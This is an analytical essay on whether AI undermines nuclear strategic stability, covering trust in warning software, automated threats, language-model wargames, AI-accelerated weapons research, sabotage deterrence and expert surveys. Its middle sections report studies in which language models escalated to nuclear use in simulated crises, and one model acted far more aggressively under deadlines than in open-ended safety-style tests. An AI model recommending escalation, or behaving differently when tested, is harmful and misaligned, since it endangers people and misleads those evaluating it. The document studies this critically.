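In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz observes that there is a logical case both for and against the claim that AI undermines stability, and too little evidence to settle the matter. He theorizes that each case may be right at a different time, because people's trust in a technology and its performance change at different rates.

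| Period | Trust compared with performance | Main danger in a warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Too high | Officers believe a false alarm |
| Trust gap | Too low | Officers ignore software that correctly identifies a false alarm |
| Calibration | About right | Errors that remain even with sensible use |

In the first period, people expect more of the technology than it can deliver. Horowitz thinks this is when AI is most likely to damage stability, because armed forces might rely on immature warning software, or might take risks in a crisis because they believe AI has found the enemy's missiles. People then become disappointed even as the technology continues to improve, which produces the trust gap. His example is the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. With enough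 experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

The sequence is not fixed. An accident could lead an organisation to reject AI entirely, even where it would help. Research by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to be overconfident about it, so training could shorten the first period. A small trust gap might even be useful in missile warning, because an officer who slightly underrates good software will keep checking it.

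The risk also depends on how fast AI improves. If AI becomes reliable quickly, armed forces will spend less time using unreliable systems, and if it improves very slowly, they won't deploy it. Horowitz sees the greatest risk in between, when a system is impressive enough to attract buyers but still has serious faults. This view may be too optimistic about fast progress. People learn how far to trust a system by using it for a long time, and if a better version with different weaknesses replaces it every year, officers may always be learning to use a new one.

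### Speed combined with judgement

Horowitz accepts that hypersonic weapons and other technologies can also speed up war and push states towards launch on warning. He thinks AI differs because it combines greater speed with overconfidence and leads people to hand over judgement to an algorithm. Time pressure already pushes people from slow, deliberate thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2, towards quick, intuitive judgements, which he calls System 1. A president with six minutes to interpret a radar screen has to make a hurried judgement, but can avoid making one by accepting a confident recommendation from an AI system.

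The risk of faulty judgement by AI is the strongest argument that AI is different in kind from the other technologies. But the danger still depends on those technologies, because fast missiles leave little time to check what AI recommends. With a day to decide, advisers could question the recommendation and look for other evidence. Missiles therefore amplify a threat that comes from AI, whereas usually the main threat comes from satellites and missiles and AI amplifies it.

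Faster detection could give leaders more time to deliberate, but whether they did so or accepted the software's answer would depend on how much they trusted the software.

### Which states would take the risk

A calculation shows why states that are confident in their second-strike forces might take fewer risks with AI, as Horowitz expects. Suppose a warning has probability *q* of being real. Launching on a false alarm does harm *F*, and failing to launch when an attack is real does additional harm *M*. Launching is better only if *q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *F*, or equivalently, if *q* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

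Let *F* be 10. A country with many submarines at sea loses little by waiting, because it could still retaliate, so let *M* be 1. It should launch only if it is more than 91 per cent sure that it is under attack. For a country that would lose its whole arsenal, *M* might also be 10, which would lower the threshold to 50 per cent, roughly Petrov's estimate in 1983. The second country has much more reason to want software that never misses an attack, even if it gives more false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack than about false alarms, and that this was partly why China was investing in AI to support decisions.

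By this reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan should be more tempted by automation than the United States. Russia fits less well, because it has a large second-strike force yet has shown interest in nuclear-armed drones such as Poseidon. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies heavily on nuclear weapons because it considers its conventional forces inferior, which is a different motive from fear of losing its second strike.

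He adds that autocrats may be more willing to automate because they distrust their own soldiers. An algorithm can't join a coup or refuse an order to launch, and it leaves fewer people between the ruler and the weapons. But rulers who want to control everything may dislike delegating power to a machine.

If Horowitz is right, a state's insecurity is the underlying cause, and AI is the means by which it becomes dangerous. But AI can also create the insecurity. If better surveillance software made a country doubt that its mobile missiles would survive an attack, *M* would rise, the country's threshold would fall, and it would have more reason to automate its warning system.

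### Reasons to expect caution

Horowitz doubts that armed forces would behave as foolishly as many predictions of disaster assume. Armed forces want reliable weapons, and software that might fail because of poor training data doesn't meet their standards. They test equipment strictly, and difficulty in validating AI has been a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation, above all over nuclear weapons. The people whom AI would replace make mistakes too, especially when tired, angry or badly trained.

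These are good reasons to doubt that a government would let software launch missiles on its own. They apply less to software that only advises, because a government can keep a person in charge and still get the Patriot result. Perimeter also shows that a frightened government may accept risks others would consider foolish. Horowitz calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat" to his argument that states will avoid arming uncrewed vehicles with nuclear weapons.

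### Experiments with automated threats

Leaders might sometimes want to give up control. Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then has to swerve. An automated launch system could have the same effect, since fear of suicide would not stop a computer from carrying out a threat.

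Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British respondents. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Everyone first read a vague version of the warning. In a second version, Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. Some read that Putin would decide whether to launch, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically.

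In the first study, conducted with 800 members of the public in 2023, explicit threats of both kinds worked better than the vague one. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. When a computer rather than Putin would decide, respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and the risk of accidental nuclear use about 13 points higher. The share strongly opposed to crossing the line was also higher, at 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

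The second study, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence stressing that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Respondents still found automated threats more believable, but were no longer significantly less willing to defy them. The third study questioned 117 members of Parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, and saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, or expected backing down to be easier to justify to voters.

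These results are evidence of a limited temptation. The respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would find that hard to prove, because outsiders cannot see its software. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to tearing out the steering wheel but being unable to throw it out of the window.

The experiments are also better evidence about automation than about AI. The imaginary system launches if radars or satellites detect NATO missiles or aircraft, a rule that could have been written in the 1970s. Respondents might have reacted differently to the words "artificial intelligence" than to "an automatic switch", but the studies didn't compare the two.

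### Language models in simulated crises

Automated launch systems carry out decisions that their designers specified in advance, whereas a language model can generate advice about a crisis that nobody foresaw. Researchers have therefore begun to test what these models would recommend.

In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models control imaginary nations that could send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Each simulation began either in peace or after an invasion or cyberattack. On each simulated day, the models chose actions and another language model described the consequences. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

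In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer games between three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

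At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options to concede, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, but a random feature of the game, meant to represent accidents, raised its choice to the maximum.

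Deadlines appeared to change GPT-5.2's behavior greatly. In open-ended games, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. When the scenario had a time limit, it used them in every game and won six of eight. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look much more restrained than it was. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario.

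The games also encouraged aggression. They had winners and losers, one leader's profile described him as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. A model that attacked may have been playing its assigned role well. But the rules did not force escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

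According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the study is more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it. Payne describes the scenarios as "deliberately artificial" and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

### A larger test with a different result

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts. Half of the scenarios were about escalation. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

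Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. These are shares of individual answers, whereas Payne's 95 per cent is the share of games in which nuclear use occurred at least once. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. Repetition could therefore explain a large part of the gap. The rest may come from the pressure to win, the opponent's moves and differences between the models.

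The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who consulted such a system might get a nuclear recommendation partly by chance. The most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference may not be bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But if an American analyst asked a model to predict North Korea's behaviour, the same tendency might produce an alarming forecast, which would raise the American estimate of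 *p*.

### What simulations can't show

Neither study shows whether AI advice is more dangerous than human advice, because neither had people answer the same questions. The nearest comparison is a wargame of a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. People also escalate in wargames. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a game in which 11 to 21 per cent of human groups in one scenario launched a nuclear attack after learning of a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system.

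The format of the questions also affects the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. A real adviser could also ask for more information or suggest consulting an ally.

A military system would have its own instructions, documents and software tools, any of which could change how the model behaves. Officers would see the model's output first, and their superiors would compare it with other sources. The simulations leave out these people, so they can't show whether anyone would accept a dangerous recommendation. Research on automation bias suggests that some would, but most of it is about pilots and missile crews making quick technical judgements, not leaders deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

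### AI in nuclear operations in 2026

Governments have been slower to put AI into nuclear systems than these experiments might suggest. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, said in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to people.

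By June 2026, nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp's (2026) reassessment of their article from two years earlier. Work continued on some nuclear uses, such as the cybersecurity of NC3, but the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

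Early-warning systems may be the next to use AI. Agahi describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is a missile, and is meant to reduce false tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Software could also detect faulty sensors, which would help because technical failures caused several Cold War false alarms.

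This pattern fits Horowitz's expectation that armed forces would be cautious with nuclear weapons themselves. It also fits Shanahan's concern that AI will influence nuclear decisions from outside NC3, since intelligence analysis is among the areas where the Pentagon is adopting AI fastest. In a crisis, the same analysts and software could interpret the movements of a nuclear-armed rival.

Agahi draws a warning from the war with Iran, in which the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets much faster. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of what can happen when nobody adequately verifies the intelligence behind a target. Such mistakes also happen without AI, as in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in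 Belgrade after its analysts put the wrong building on a target list. But if AI lets the same number of people approve many more targets in a day, they have less time to check each one.

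## AI as a source of other new technologies

In Johnson's 2020 argument, AI comes near the end of a sequence, after computers, sensors and missiles. If AI began to invent new sensors and missiles, it would come before them instead. A sonar that exposed submarines, or an interceptor cheap enough to stop a large missile attack, would then be a result of progress in AI, even if the device itself contained no AI.

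This argument has four premises:

1. AI speeds up research.
2. The gain reaches military technology, such as sensors, missile defences, cyber weapons and new materials.
3. A lead compounds, because the country with the best AI uses it to build still better AI.
4. Rivals expect to lose their nuclear deterrents and act on that fear before any new weapon exists.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) make most of this argument in *Part III* of a study of tamper-resistant AI chips. They worry that countries behind in AI might find it practically impossible to catch up while rapid growth continues, and that the leader's new technologies could undermine both nuclear and conventional deterrents. Governments could agree to limit a technology they can foresee, such as advanced missile defence, but Aarne and Petrie are more concerned about ways of stopping missiles or striking first that nobody has thought of yet.

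### How much AI speeds up research

The best current evidence is about research on AI itself. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate came from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

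If the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads took no time, and AI did not speed up the rest, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because supervision takes time. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic judged AI to have made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one step of a process helps only until the next slowest step sets the pace. At Anthropic that step became human review of the code Claude wrote, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

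Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. The next month, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to design, train and debug its successors. The two statements could both be true if each advance is harder than the last, because a laboratory may then need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace.

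AI therefore speeds up research on AI, at least at Anthropic. It is less certain whether each gain will speed up the next, and Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. None of these figures covers weapons research, where testing can be slower. A new sonar, for example, has to be tested at sea with a ship and a submarine to detect, while new code can often be tested within minutes.

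### From a design to a deployed weapon

Amdahl's law applies to weapons development. Suppose a new network for detecting submarines would take 12 years to develop and deploy, including four years of research and design (these numbers are invented).

| | Research and design | Testing, manufacturing and deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| **AI makes research ten times faster** | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years |
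| **AI also doubles the speed of the other stages** | 0.4 years | 4 years | 4.4 years |

Making research ten times faster saves 3.6 years, and just doubling the speed of everything else saves another four. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that AI will soon allow very rapid manufacturing of weapons.

People and organisations cause delays as well. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, writes in Perry World House and RAND's collection that even a brilliant AI-generated design for a drone swarm would need factories and production processes before it could become a working part of an armed force. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things. He suspects AI's most important military effect could be to make one country's defence industry much more efficient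 than any other's.

The delay would be shortest for cyber weapons, which are software and need no factory. Faster research could produce them almost directly, although attackers would still struggle to test them against a real nuclear command network. New materials have to work in a laboratory before anyone can build with them. A national missile defence would be among the slowest to build, since it needs large numbers of interceptors as well as radars and satellites. If AI creates new nuclear dangers, cyber weapons are therefore likely to be among the first.

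### What faster research can't change

Better research can't remove the physical limits that make submarines hard to find. Fearon adds that some things are unpredictable in practice to any computer. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a line of attack, an AI system has no data from which to predict the choice.

Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Fearon doubts that a country could rely on a disarming strike it had never rehearsed. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be 37 per cent. If AI cut the failure rate of each step from 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, that chance would rise to 90 per cent. But without a realistic test, a leader would not know whether the chance was 37 or 90 per cent.

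The other side could also respond. Fearon notes that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. A country facing perfect missile defences might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. Someone can always reply that a sufficiently advanced AI would find the smugglers as well. Fearon compares this style of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along, because no policy could protect against an AI with unlimited powers.

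Fearon is persuasive about whether a country could escape nuclear retaliation altogether, but instability requires much less than that. He accepts that AI could weaken second-strike forces as countries now deploy them, and that the race to restore them could itself be dangerous. Smuggled warheads, for example, would preserve deterrence, but few people would call the result stable.

### Whether a lead compounds

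A head start doesn't compound just because progress is exponential. Suppose that countries A and B both double their research output every year and that A is a year ahead. A always produces twice as much as B, and its lead stays at one year. The head start compounds only if A's output grows faster than B's. If A's output doubled every six months instead, A would be producing 16 times as much as B after three years.

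Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why the leader might not pull away like this. More computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make catching up easier than advancing the frontier. Followers can also train their own models on a leading model's answers, or steal the model. But they acknowledge that AI might discover ever more efficient ways to train AI, which could allow large leads to develop quickly.

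A short lead in AI also matters less when weapons take years to build. If A's AI is one year ahead and designs a submarine-detection network that takes eight years to test, build and deploy, B's AI could reach the same level with seven years left to work on a countermeasure. But B would have to know what A was building, and a cyber weapon might not leave B that time.

Whether countries race depends partly on how much they think the winner would gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. On their illustrative scale, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They then lower the 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination, and the 2 to 1, because a mutual race creates dangers that include nuclear instability.

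Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised numbers, a country no longer gains by racing if its rival holds back, but racing is still better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races. A country that took its rival's choice as given would therefore never do worse by racing. They reply that the rival's choice isn't fixed, because restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race.

Let *r* be the chance that the rival races if the country does, and *s* the chance that it races if the country holds back. With the same payoffs, racing is worth 3 − 2*r* and holding back is worth 3 − 3*s*, so restraint is better only if *s* is less than two-thirds of *r*. If the rival would otherwise race with 90 per cent probability, restraint would have to bring that below 60 per cent.

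### Fear of weapons that don't exist yet

A weapon that a country expects its rival to build creates a different danger from one already in service. In the model of countries A and B, *h*, the advantage of striking first, rises when A deploys a system for tracking B's missiles. If B only expects A to build the system, *h* stays the same for now, but peace becomes less valuable to B because it gives A time to finish.

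In the original model, B scores 1 for peace and 0.5 for striking while A waits. Suppose B comes to believe that A will be able to disarm it within five years, and that peace is therefore worth only 0.4. B now does better by striking, even if *p* is zero, meaning B is certain that A has no plan to attack today. Hotlines and better warning systems would not help, since they work by reducing *p*.

Strategists call such an attack preventive, because the attacker would rather fight now than later. An attack is pre-emptive if the attacker thinks its enemy is about to strike. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Israel wanted to stop it from getting them.

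An attack to stop AI development need not be nuclear. Karl Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and researchers as possible targets, and missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as possible means. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more to stability than how close it really is to a breakthrough. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first country to develop AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

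Countries have responded to expected technologies before. According to Fearon, Russia appears to have developed the nuclear-armed Poseidon underwater drone partly out of concern about American missile defences. Those defences could not stop a large Russian attack, so the concern was apparently about what they might become. This is good evidence that expectations can cause an arms race, but not that they lead to preventive war.

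Preventive war over AI may be unlikely. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies make the breakthroughs and then copy them, in which case spying on a laboratory would be more useful than destroying it. Fearon considers a premeditated nuclear first strike improbable and worries more about mutual fear during a crisis. But a country that is strong today and falling behind in AI has a motive to act early, and Aarne and Petrie warn that it might use its military advantage while it still has one.

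The length of the uncertain period could also matter. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when states can only guess at each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, by contrast, argues that speed is the problem, because hurried competitors neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but governments that expect AI to decide the balance of power have strong reasons to keep their progress secret.

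### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, suggest that fear of a rival's AI could promote stability. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities. Sabotage could range from covert interference with model training to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expected this response, none would dare to try for a monopoly. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

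The analogy is weakest on how well each side can see what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China can't monitor each other's AI development well enough. Each might miss a real advance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford also doubts that the threat of sabotage would hold rivals back.

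Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage would only delay AI, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. They also fear that improved security could rule out hacking and covert sabotage, leaving missiles as the only way to carry out the threat. A government that wrongly believed its rival was secretly training a dangerous model might then fire at a data centre and risk nuclear escalation. Still, they don't reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater.

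Unlike most dangers in this debate, a war that began this way could not have started over satellites or hypersonic missiles instead of AI. AI would be a but-for cause of the war even if the feared weapon turned out to be impossible. Rivalry would also be a cause, since a country would be unlikely to bomb an ally's laboratories over the same progress.

### What would count as evidence

To learn whether AI has become the source of other military technologies, historians or analysts would need to compare weapons programmes that relied heavily on AI with similar ones that did not. Published figures on AI research can't answer this question. If the AI-reliant programmes went from an idea to a deployed weapon much faster on similar budgets, AI would be the likely explanation. If only their design stage was faster, testing and manufacturing would still limit how quickly new weapons could be deployed.

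The history of a particular weapon could also help show how much AI contributed to the danger. Suppose AI proposed a new kind of submarine detector and another team, working without AI, arrived at the same design a year later. AI would have brought the danger forward by a year, a much smaller effect than creating a danger that would not otherwise have existed for decades. If leads in AI compound, countries' military advantages would follow the quality of their AI more closely than their spending or the size of their factories.

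Secrecy would make all of this hard to observe. Aarne and Petrie point out that anyone trying to confirm, over the long term, that a country wasn't working on unforeseen ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent would have to monitor its entire research system. Outsiders might therefore see rivals' reactions first. If governments put missiles on higher alert, ordered more warheads or threatened data centres, and cited a rival's AI research as the reason, AI would already be a cause of instability, even if it had not invented anything.

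## Expert surveys that compare technologies

Researchers can ask experts to score AI, hypersonic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and other technologies on the same scale for how much they add to the danger of nuclear war. No experiment can make this comparison. Marina Favaro, then at King's College London, ran such a survey in 2021. In 2022, she and two colleagues at a peace research institute in Hamburg published a longer survey of a smaller panel. Both studies used machine learning to group the technologies by the effects experts expected them to have.

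### Ten technologies in a British crisis

In the King's College study, Favaro cut a list of 21 candidate technologies to ten and asked experts how each would affect an existing crisis between the United Kingdom and another nuclear power over the following ten years. In January and February 2021, 61 experts answered the survey, 58 per cent from the policy world and 42 per cent from science and technology. Favaro asked them to score only the technologies they knew well. Each expert scored 3.8 technologies on average, so each technology was scored by about 23 experts on average.

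Some questions were about impact: whether the technology could help to deliver a disarming first strike, whether it would strengthen or erode NC3, give leaders more time or less, or spread false information, and whether there were credible defences against it. Others were about feasibility, meaning how far costs, training, regulation, law and technical problems would hold the technology back in Britain. Favaro converted the answers to a common scale, on which 5 meant high impact or high feasibility.

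| Technology | Impact | Feasibility | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite missiles | 3.84 | 2.68 | Compress |
| Satellite jamming and spoofing | 3.75 | 3.68 | Distort |
| Hypersonic missiles | 3.73 | 3.30 | Compress |
| Deepfakes | 3.71 | 3.62 | Distort |
| AI-powered cyber operations | 3.69 | 3.05 | Compress |
| Satellites that approach other satellites | 3.58 | 3.29 | Compress |
| Robot swarms | 3.20 | 3.23 | Compress |
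| Directed-energy weapons | 2.83 | 3.41 | Thwart |
| AI for surveillance | 2.75 | 3.74 | Illuminate |
| Small satellites for surveillance | 2.44 | 4.29 | Illuminate |

(Spoofing means sending a satellite receiver false signals, and deepfakes are realistic forgeries of audio or video.)

The groups come from an algorithm called k-means clustering. Suppose experts score four technologies on whether they could help disarm an enemy and whether they could spread false information. In this invented example, hypersonic missiles get 5 and 1, anti-satellite missiles 4 and 2, deepfakes 1 and 5, and jamming 2 and 4. Each technology is then a point on a graph.

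To form two groups, the algorithm starts with two centres, such as hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite missiles. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, so deepfakes and jamming join the anti-satellite missiles. It then moves each centre to the average of its group. The second centre moves to about (2.3, 3.7). Anti-satellite missiles are now closer to hypersonic missiles, so they switch groups. No more points switch after that, so the algorithm stops with the two missiles in one group and deepfakes and jamming in the other. With more questions, the same steps work in more dimensions.

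The algorithm groups technologies without showing what the members have in common, so Favaro discussed the groups with seven of the respondents to work that out. Technologies that "distort" corrupt the information leaders rely on. Those that "compress" speed up a conflict and leave less time for decisions. Directed-energy weapons could "thwart" a nuclear attack by shooting down missiles, and surveillance tools "illuminate" by giving leaders a clearer picture.

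AI is in at least three of the four groups. Deepfakes, which are made with machine learning, are in "distort". AI-powered cyber operations and robot swarms are in "compress", and AI for surveillance is in "illuminate".

The experts judged the "distort" group the most worrying because it combined high impact with high feasibility. It scored only slightly above the "compress" group on average impact (3.73 compared with 3.61) but further above it on feasibility (3.65 compared with 3.11). The ranking therefore depends mostly on feasibility, which the experts scored for Britain alone. China, Russia and the United States already had hypersonic missiles, and Britain's difficulty in building its own would not reduce the danger to a British prime minister facing a Russian one.

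### AI split into four applications

*Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn 2022), the Hamburg study, divided AI into four entries on a list of twelve technologies. In autumn 2021, 30 experts each scored at least five of the twelve. Each technology had 54 questions, 48 of which required a number. The survey produced about 8,000 data points, or roughly 14 answers to each question about each technology.

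The questions covered arms race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles, such as the duty to spare civilians. The stability questions focused on America's nuclear rivalries with Russia and China. Thirty-two questions came in pairs, which let the researchers compare a technology's expected benefits with its expected harms. For example, experts scored from 0 to 5 how much a technology could increase the time for decisions in a crisis, and then how much it could reduce that time.

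| Application of AI | Effect on crisis stability | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and surveillance | Strengthens | A clearer picture could prevent inadvertent escalation | Automation bias and hurried decisions |
| Weapons | Weakens | American allies could deter larger forces | Drone swarms could support a disarming strike |
| Cyber operations | Weakens | Defenders could find flaws in NC3 | Attackers could corrupt information |
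| Information warfare | Weakens | AI could detect fakes | Officials could disagree about what to believe |

The experts also expected AI for command and surveillance to strengthen arms race stability, and the other three applications to weaken it. If they were right, whether AI makes nuclear war more likely depends on what armed forces use AI for.

The net benefit from command and surveillance was small, however. Its average benefits and harms were closer to equal than those of any of the other eleven technologies. The label "strengthens" shows only which average was higher. By the same rule, synthetic biology, which could include engineered pathogens, also "strengthens" crisis stability, a result few people would take literally.

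Experts expected six technologies to weaken crisis stability: three applications of AI, and anti-satellite, hypersonic and directed-energy weapons. The researchers divided AI into four entries but gave hypersonic weapons only one, so AI's three places on this list don't mean that it accounts for half of the danger.

### Whether similar technologies have similar effects

Favaro and colleagues also ran k-means clustering on the answers and obtained five clusters.

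| Cluster | Technologies | Harm to arms race stability | Harm to crisis stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic and non-kinetic warfare | AI for information warfare; anti-satellite, directed-energy and hypersonic weapons | Medium to high | High |
| Militarised AI | AI for cyber operations, for weapons, and for command and surveillance | Low to high | Medium |
| Human enhancement | Physical and cognitive enhancement of soldiers | Low | Medium |
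| Militarised quantum technology | Quantum technology for codes and cyber operations, and for command and surveillance | Low to medium | Low |
| Weaponised biotechnology | Synthetic biology | Medium | Low to medium |

The technologies in the cluster rated most harmful to stability have little in common technically. Experts gave similar scores to fake videos and hypersonic missiles, for example. Favaro and colleagues conclude that studying one technology at a time hides such similarities. This supports analysts who treat AI as part of a wider group of technologies, at least in information warfare.

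But seven of the twelve technologies share a cluster only with technologies of the same kind. The remaining three applications of AI form one cluster, the two kinds of human enhancement another, and the two uses of quantum technology a third. This may be because similar technologies have similar effects, or because experts tend to give similar answers about anything labelled "AI".

The "militarised AI" cluster also combines applications that experts expected to have different effects. They expected command and surveillance to help in a crisis, but weapons and cyber operations to do harm. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the cluster for deciding which uses of AI are dangerous.

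### How stable the clusters are

Six technologies appear in both studies in roughly the same form: AI for surveillance, AI for cyber operations, AI-generated disinformation, and anti-satellite, hypersonic and directed-energy weapons. Of the 15 possible pairs, only anti-satellite and hypersonic weapons were grouped together in both studies. Directed-energy weapons were alone in the British study but in the most harmful cluster in the Hamburg one. AI for cyber operations was grouped with hypersonic missiles in the British study and with other uses of AI in the Hamburg one.

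The studies had different panels, rivalries and questions, and the questions alone can change the result. In the invented example, hypersonic and anti-satellite missiles formed one group, and deepfakes and jamming formed the other. Suppose the survey had two more questions about threats to satellites, and anti-satellite missiles and jamming scored 5 on both while the other two technologies scored 1. The tightest grouping would then pair anti-satellite missiles with jamming and hypersonic missiles with deepfakes, even though the experts' answers to the original questions were the same.

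Both teams tested their clusters. In the British study, technologies in different groups always had significantly different scores. This supports the grouping less than it may seem to, because the algorithm had used those same scores to separate the technologies. The Hamburg team had only 12 technologies to sort on 48 measures. With so many measures, the distances between points can become nearly equal, which makes assigning a point to its nearest centre almost meaningless. The team checked that this had not happened. Its clusters scored below 0.5 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, and the team considered this reasonable.

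### Why surveillance scored well

The questions may also have favoured AI for command and surveillance. In the Hamburg survey, a technology could help in a crisis in four ways: by improving NC3, improving information, giving leaders more time or making them more aware of the situation. Armed forces want this kind of AI because they hope it will do those things. Only one of the ten scored questions about crises concerned a disarming first strike.

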